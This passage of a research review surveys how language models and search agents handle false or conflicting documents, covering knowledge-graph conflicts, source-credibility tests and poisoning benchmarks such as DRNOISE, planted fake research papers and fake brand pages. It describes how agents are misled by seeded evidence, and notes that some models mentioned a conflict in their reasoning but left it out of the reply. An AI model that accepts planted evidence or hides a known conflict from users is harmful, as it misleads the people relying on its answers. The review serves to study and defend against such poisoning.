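| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.8 | 27.5 | 19.5 |

The other three types called for a balanced summary. Yang and colleagues estimated how much each piece of evidence contributed to a summary by measuring how much less likely the summary became without it. All seven models relied too heavily on the first piece. In Llama-3.1-8B's summaries of ambiguous questions, the first piece accounted for 69% of the total contribution, although the questions had about three pieces on average. Xie and colleagues found the reverse for the older Llama2-7B, which favoured the second of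 two passages.

Yang and colleagues then shifted the internal activity of two open models toward the average of the models' responses to each piece read alone. This roughly doubled Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on changes over time, to 38.7%. They say they haven't tried the method on real, noisy search results.

### Do synthetic tests rank systems correctly?

A synthetic test can give unrealistic scores and still be useful if it ranks systems correctly. In ContextConflict, GPT-5 scored highest on misinformation, but it had also written some of the false evidence. It may be the best model on this task or may have had an advantage on text it wrote itself.

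A 2025 study examined this problem for synthetic questions and answers, without misleading documents. In it, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, had GPT-4o write about 100 questions and answers for each of four document collections. They ranked the same question-answering systems on these and on a similar number of human-written questions, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau:

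$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

The score ranges from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones. Four systems make six pairs, so two rankings that disagree on one pair score (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

When the systems differed only in their search settings, such as how many passages they retrieved, the rankings agreed fairly well. Tau averaged 0.84 when the researchers scored answers by BLEU, which counts phrases shared with the reference answer, and 0.67 when they scored them by similarity of meaning. When the systems used different language models, agreement was often weak and sometimes negative. Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the synthetic questions were simpler and more specific than real ones, and that GPT-4o's style may have favoured GPT-4o itself. With only four or five systems in each ranking,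 reversing the order of one or two pairs can change tau a lot.

The results from Yuan and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison for altered passages. They tested five decoding methods: the three described above, one related to CAD, and one that samples 40 answers and takes a vote. For each of the three models in their main results, the ranking by exact match on name-swapped passages and the ranking on all the original Natural Questions passages have a tau of 0.4. This means that seven of the ten pairs of methods are in the same order, compared with five expected by chance. For all three models, the method related to CAD ranks higher on name swaps than on the original passages. Some score differences are very small, so the exact orders aren't reliable, but name swaps seem to be only a weak guide to which method works best on real passages.

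### Why researchers still manufacture conflicts

Natural conflicts seldom have an answer that everyone can be sure of. In the study of Google results by Liu, Ning and colleagues, one worker annotated each question. An author checked 50 of the questions and agreed with the workers on the correct answer 88% of the time. The workers' most common reason for choosing an answer was that most of the results supported it. A model that only counts sources could therefore score well on such a test without judging which source is right.

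Natural conflicts also lack a matched control. GPT-4o-mini scored 54.1 on questions with consistent search results and 42.5 on questions with conflicting ones, but the two sets contained different questions. Nearly 40% of the questions beginning with "how" had conflicting results, against about 20% of those beginning with "who", and the model scored lower on "how" questions than on "who" questions even when both had conflicting results. Some of the 11.6-point gap may therefore come from the questions themselves. Liu and colleagues also swapped names in half of the search results for a fixed set of 3,610 questions. After training on explanations, Phi-3 scored 37.3 with the original results and 33.2 with the altered ones. The questions were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the drop.

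Manufactured passages may be close enough to natural ones for testing the simpler task of noticing that documents disagree. In Liu and colleagues' tests for *ConflictScore*, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly classified 92.5% of items on the Natural Questions half of MacNoise, 93.8% on the TriviaQA half, and 91.7% on real web pages about controversial questions. It gave more false alarms on the real pages, recognising 83.5% of the cases without a conflict, compared with about 95% for MacNoise. One source of error was pages containing arguments on both sides, such as an article that presents evidence for and against the idea that cats understand human emotions and then ends on a sceptical note.

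Researchers can also combine the two approaches by adding one false source to real search results. Khatri and colleagues did this because only four of their 406 test queries involved misinformation. They compared Gemini with decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of options instead of writing text. The decision models labelled the altered results as misinformation less reliably than Gemini did, but the probability they assigned to that label still helped distinguish results with a planted source from those without one.

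## Tests of current models and search agents

Many of the models in the experiments described so far are out of date, and researchers nearly always chose the documents the models read. In experiments from 2026, newer models still often followed a false document, even when they could search for more evidence. The newest models tested include GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the results may not hold for stronger models released since.

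### Text against a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph stores facts as triples, such as (Richard Nixon, place of death, New York City). *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, April 2026) tested 12 models on triples and Wikipedia-style text that contradicted each other. Its benchmark, ConflictQA, is unrelated to the 2023 dataset of the same name, which contains the counter-memories of Xie and colleagues.

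For each question, GPT-4o proposed a plausible wrong answer. The researchers put it in place of the right one in the triples, and GPT-4o then wrote a passage to match the false triples. The same wrong answer therefore exists in a rule-made and a machine-written form. The prompt warned that the evidence might conflict, and each model received the evidence in both orders. The table gives F1 scores on 802 questions that either source could answer alone:

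| Model | No conflict | False triples, true text | True triples, false text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 88.20 | 53.93 | 62.65 |
| GPT-4o | 88.44 | 54.39 | 70.43 |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.17 | 46.74 | 68.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90.42 | 43.60 | 66.64 |
| o3-mini | 90.06 | 51.00 | 66.66 |

F1 gives partial credit, so a reply that contains a question's only right answer plus a wrong one scores 67. GPT-5.1's exact match with false triples was only 32.05, so some of its other replies were partly right. The much older GPT-3.5-Turbo had a higher F1 in that setting.

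Here the name swaps did more damage than GPT-4o's writing, the opposite of GPT-3.5's results on MacNoise. The format is probably the reason, since a triple has no surrounding text for a new name to clash with. Zhao and colleagues also suggest that models rely on triples because they are short and explicit. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised exact match for 11 of the 12 models when the triples were false, but it made weaker models such as Qwen3-8B more likely to follow false text. Even GPT-4o sometimes did this. It gave both New York City and Los Angeles when asked directly where Nixon died, but after reasoning step by step it wrongly chose Los Angeles because the text supporting that answer was more detailed.

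The researchers also tried a prompt that has the model list every candidate answer with a reason before choosing one. GPT-4o's score with false triples rose from 54.4 to 63.3, but its score with false text fell from 70.4 to 63.7. For o3-mini, the two scores ended at 57.4 and 57.8. The prompt seems to have removed the models' preference for triples without helping them work out which source was wrong.

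Name swaps may also be less clumsy when a language model helps make them. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) used GPT-4o to help produce both name swaps and fuller rewrites of evidence. Three people judged each of 100 examples, and by majority vote they rated 94% of the swaps and 90% of the rewrites plausible and free of obvious artifacts. The sample is too small for that gap to mean much. Mismatches were far more common in Hong and colleagues' rule-made passages than in these swaps, so rewriting the whole passage may not be the only way to avoid them.

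### Whether models mention the conflict

A model that repeats a false claim from a document may only be following its instructions. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested eight model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on documents with simple false claims, such as the wrong director for a film. When told to use only the document, the models followed it 95% to 99% of the time.

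In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (November 2026), Luo, Rath and colleagues studied whether models tell the user about a conflict. They tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on exam questions in psychology, economics and health. One language model picked the most believable wrong answer to each question. Another, which was not given the correct answer, wrote a document supporting that wrong answer and produced casual, encyclopedic and formal versions. The researchers kept the 86 questions that every tested model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without documents. They did not make rule-based versions for comparison.

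With encyclopedic documents and multiple-choice questions, the models usually switched to the document's answer, and only about a third of their replies mentioned a conflict. The models were much more likely to keep the right answer when their reply mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the reply.

Luo and colleagues ran the same test on the 2023 ConflictQA and on FaithEval, a set of evidence for obviously false claims. The models also followed most of the ConflictQA counter-memories, though less often than the new documents, and did not follow most of the FaithEval evidence. The three sets contain different questions, so the way the documents were written may not explain these differences.

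The researchers then put the false documents into realistic requests, such as updating a personal blog or drafting an official leaflet. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more often as the documents became more formal, while the other models mostly complied whatever the format. Models mentioned a conflict in nearly all replies to the least plausible documents but in only about a quarter of replies to the most plausible ones. This result is partly circular, because the tested models also supplied the plausibility ratings, and a model will tend to object to a claim it rates as implausible.

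### Named sources and repetition

A model's memory can't affect its choice between two documents if the facts are invented. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) took 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities and changed one attribute at a time, such as a date of birth or a headquarters. They adjusted the numbers by rule and used a language model to propose many of the other values, and one of the researchers checked them all. They presented the original and altered versions as tables, so that neither had an advantage in style.

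They tested 13 open models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. For each pair of tables, they measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of answer A:

$$SP = P(A \mid \text{tables with sources}) - P(A \mid \text{tables alone})$$

If a model gives A a probability of 50% without sources, and 62% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, the score is 12 points in favour of the agency. Eleven of the 13 models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

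When a social media user's table appeared twice and a government agency's appeared once, every model favoured the user's table, reversing the original order of preference. The average shift was 30 points. Separate tables from two users produced a shift of 34 points, but naming both users above one table produced a shift of only 6. The models responded mainly to repeated text and much less to the number of sources. A prompt explaining that repetition should not matter helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order.

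### When the system does its own searching

A search agent is a language model that decides what to search for, reads the results and chooses when to stop. It can look for more evidence, compare sources and check a claim against original records, but it can also stop too soon or carry a false claim from one step to the next. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (Bi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a televised investigation from March 2026 that seeded the web with fake reviews of a nonexistent fitness tracker called the Apollo-9. Several chatbots then recommended it.

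Access to tools doesn't guarantee that an agent will resolve a conflict. In *Accurate but Not Humble*, Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave agents two passages per question, drawn from ConflictQA (2023) and WikiContradict, and let them use their usual tools. An agent running GPT-5 was right 58.4% of the time when both passages agreed with the right answer and 3.2% when the passages contradicted each other. With Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 60.0% and 6.5%. A program scored these answers by matching them against a reference, so it may have marked some replies wrong for presenting both versions.

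### One false summary among true records

*DRNOISE* (July 2026) is a benchmark that tests agents on the same tasks with and without a single false document. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No true document states the answer, so the agent has to combine a vendor directory, certificate dates and delivery records, which lead to Brindle Components. A second set of records, on payments and gate arrivals, leads to the same answer. The false document is a short trade-magazine review that names Orison Fabrication instead.

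The benchmark has 100 tasks of ten types, including ranking candidates and adding up costs. The researchers wrote the tasks and all 1,750 task documents by hand, and there is no machine-written version. They checked that each task had only one right answer, that both sets of records led to it, and that the false summary contradicted those records. The agents searched these documents along with a large background collection. Each search returned excerpts from five documents, and an agent could take up to 100 steps.

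| Model | Correct without the false summary | Correct with it | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

The last column covers only tasks that the agent had solved without the summary. The four models that did well on the original tasks lost 66 to 88 percentage points. Qwen3-32B lost only 7, but it had answered few of the original tasks correctly. GPT-5.4 also fell from 70% to 22% in a different research agent, MiroFlow, so the drop doesn't depend on one particular agent design.

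GPT-5.4 found at least one true record in every task, with or without the summary. With the summary, however, it averaged 4.5 searches instead of 7.1 and retrieved a complete set of records in 16 tasks instead of 45. Besides stopping early, the agent sometimes gave a final answer that contradicted records it had already received. This happened in two of the three failed runs that the researchers read closely.

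They separate these two failures with a simple formula. Let *r* be the probability that the agent finds evidence against the false answer before it stops. Let *δ*<sub>0</sub> be the probability that it gives the false answer without such evidence, and *δ*<sub>1</sub> the probability that it does so despite having found some. The overall probability of the false answer is

$$d = (1-r)\,\delta_0 + r\,\delta_1$$

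Even an agent that always uses contrary evidence correctly (*δ*<sub>1</sub> = 0) can fail often. Suppose it needs *m* more steps to find that evidence, has a probability *s* of stopping before each one, and gives the false answer whenever it stops early. It then fails with probability

$$1-(1-s)^m$$

An agent with a 30% chance of stopping at each of four steps has a 76% chance of stopping at one of them. A larger search budget wouldn't help, because the agent stops before using it. This is a constructed case, not an estimate for any real model, but it shows how an agent can solve every task without the summary and fail most of them with it.

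The researchers then changed one part of the test at a time, using GPT-5.4 with the false summary present:

| Change | Correct out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| General instruction to verify evidence | 28 |
| Two prompts that distinguish summaries from records | 67 and 64 |
| False claim in an anonymous, hedged forum post | 35 |
| False claim in an official audit report | 12 |
| One set of records replaced by a report that states the right answer | 63 |
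| All the records supplied at once, with no searching | 91 |

The prompts about summaries and records worked well, but they pointed the models to the trap, so the results give little evidence of how a general defence would perform. Making the source look more official than a trade magazine had no effect, but the models resisted an anonymous, hedged post more easily.

Adding a report with the right answer raised the score from 12 to 63. Much of the original drop therefore occurs because the false answer is stated plainly while the correct one takes work to find. This makes *DRNOISE* harder than many everyday searches, in which a reliable page states the answer directly.

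True documents can also mislead agents, but apparently much less. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) added accurate documents that answered a similar but different question, and accuracy fell by an average of 5.9 points across 12 model-benchmark pairings. The tasks differ from those in *DRNOISE*, so the two drops are only roughly comparable.

### Thousands of machine-written documents

Also in July 2026, Zhu, Li and colleagues tested agents that write long research reports (*Is Deep Research Reliable?*). They used DeepSeek-V4 Pro to invent a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and write documents supporting it. The documents imitated papers, news articles, blogs and social media posts, and they attributed each one to an institution with high, medium or low authority. With five institutions at each level, there were 60 documents per task, or 6,000 in all.

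Five models with web search then judged every document. If any of them judged its claims to be real, the system revised the document and submitted it again. People also removed poor documents and checked every false conclusion against authoritative sources, leaving 5,933 documents. These checks guard against passages that turn out to be true, like the one about the Buffalo Bills in MacNoise. The filter also removed any document that a verifier still judged to be real, so the remaining ones may be easier to recognize as false than an unfiltered set. The study did not include hand-written or rule-made documents for comparison.

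The researchers ran two open research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, with DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro. They counted reports that endorsed the false conclusion, not those that only mentioned it. No report endorsed it without the planted documents, but an average of 54.7% did with one planted document. All three models had also served as verifiers and had judged every one of these documents false when asked to check it.

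More documents made little difference. The average peaked at 61.0% with three and was 58.3% with five. By contrast, repetition had a strong effect in the tests by Schuster and colleagues, although the models there had only two or three tables to consider. Gemini Deep Research, a commercial agent, did adopt the false conclusion more often when given more documents, in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three. The researchers had to supply its documents as local files because they couldn't alter its web search.

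Authority and style also mattered. The table gives adoption rates with three documents:

| Documents | Average of open agents | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, high authority | 61.0% | 54% |
| Paper, medium authority | 57.7% | 46% |
| Paper, low authority | 46.2% | 8% |
| Blog, high authority | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article, high authority | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post, high authority | 37.5% | 28% |

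The documents' position in the search results hardly affected how often the agents adopted the false claim, but their timing did. Adoption averaged 40.5% when the documents arrived before the research began, 44.2% when they arrived partway through, and 85.5% when they arrived just before the agent wrote its report. Further research seems to have given the agents a chance to find better evidence or drop the claim.

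Zhu and colleagues tested two defences on DeerFlow, which adopted the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports without them. A prompt that required independent confirmation of important claims lowered the range to 37–57%. A second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim lowered it to 20–58%. Using both defences gave the best results for two of the models, but Intern-S1-Pro adopted the false conclusion in 62% of reports with both, more than with either alone. The checking agent searched the same collection, including the false documents, so it could find the false claim again and accept it.

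### The same falsehood in more convincing forms

Bi and colleagues varied only the presentation of each false claim. They added pages promoting fictional brands to a collection of 72,039 real web pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote some of the added pages from scratch and made others by inserting false claims into real pages. Each claim appeared in three forms: a bare assertion, a claim worked into an ordinary guide or review, and a claim backed by invented ratings, certificates and user feedback. Each form had 770 pages.

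Ten agents answered 120 shopping questions. They got worse at recognising false evidence as it became more natural and better supported. A cautionary prompt led to more checking, but agents that had already accepted a fake brand rarely used what they found to correct themselves. Because the last of the three forms also adds apparent evidence, the result can't show how much of the effect comes from the writing alone.

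### Search results written on demand

*DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaces the search engine with Gemma-4-31B, which writes one document each time an agent searches. The researchers set separate probabilities that a document will look trustworthy, be relevant and be factually correct, and vary one at a time between 0%, 50% and 100%. Correct documents draw on evidence from the original dataset, while false ones contain deliberate, severe errors. Documents meant to look untrustworthy carry the address of a known fake or misleading website.

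In a check of 50 documents, human judgments matched the intended label 96.4% of the time for trustworthiness and 85.5% for factuality. Most of the factuality disagreements were over documents meant to be correct, so the tests had slightly more false evidence than their settings imply.

The 12 systems were GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, each at three levels of reasoning effort, and six small open search agents with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Obvious signs of an unreliable source had little effect on several of the open agents. Search-R1, for instance, was right 78% to 80% of the time at every level of trustworthiness. Relevant but false documents were generally harder to reject than irrelevant ones. The open agent DR-Tulu gave wrong answers 59.1% of the time when all the documents were false and 33.8% when all were irrelevant.

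Systems did much better on questions they could answer from memory. Given only false documents on the subject, GPT-5-mini at medium effort still answered 60% of questions correctly in HotpotQA, which is based on Wikipedia. On BrowseComp-Plus, which has obscure questions that require long searches, nearly every system scored close to zero. The systems could answer many HotpotQA questions with no documents at all, so a correct answer there doesn't show that an agent judged the evidence well.

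Rousseau and colleagues also wanted to reward caution. If *ρ* is the product of the actual rates of trustworthy, relevant and factual documents, their score is

$$RAS = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{for a right answer} \\ 1-\rho & \text{for abstaining or running out of searches} \\ 0 & \text{for a wrong or badly formatted answer} \end{cases}$$

At the lowest quality setting, GPT-5-mini at high effort was right only 27% of the time but scored 0.96. Much of that score came from using up its 100 searches, which costs a lot and leaves the user without an answer, so counting it as a deliberate abstention is generous.

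### How these designs differ from the five-passage tests

| Test | False documents | True evidence | Could memory help? | Writer of the false text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacNoise | Up to 35% of passages | Missing for many questions | Often | GPT-4 |
| *DRNOISE* | One | Always available, never stated directly | No | People |
| Zhu and colleagues | One to five | Available through search | Sometimes | DeepSeek-V4 Pro |
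| Bi and colleagues | 770 among about 73,000 pages | Real pages about other products | No, the brands are fictional | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Rousseau and colleagues | 0%, 50% or 100% of results | None at the 0% factuality setting | Often on HotpotQA | Gemma-4-31B |

Unlike the MacNoise tests, *DRNOISE* leaves every true record in place, so an agent misses evidence only if it doesn't look for it. The version that supplies all the records at once is the closest to the older tests. In that version, the false summary lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 9 points, compared with 69 when the model had to search, so a test with fixed documents would have made the model look fairly robust.

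Bi and colleagues found the reverse, with agents resisting the fake brands better when they searched than when they received all the pages at once. The results may differ partly because the full input in *DRNOISE* contained everything needed to disprove the false claim, whereas pages about real products don't disprove the existence of a fictional one. Bi and colleagues also counted an agent as exposed even if it had seen only the title of a planted page, so some agents counted as resisting may never have read the false claim.

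None of these search experiments tested agents on the same falsehood in both a rule-made and a machine-written version, as the MacNoise comparison did for GPT-3.5. *DRNOISE* would suit such a test because each task has a fixed false answer and a single false document. A language model could rewrite the 100 hand-written summaries, and a program could make another set by swapping names in a true report.
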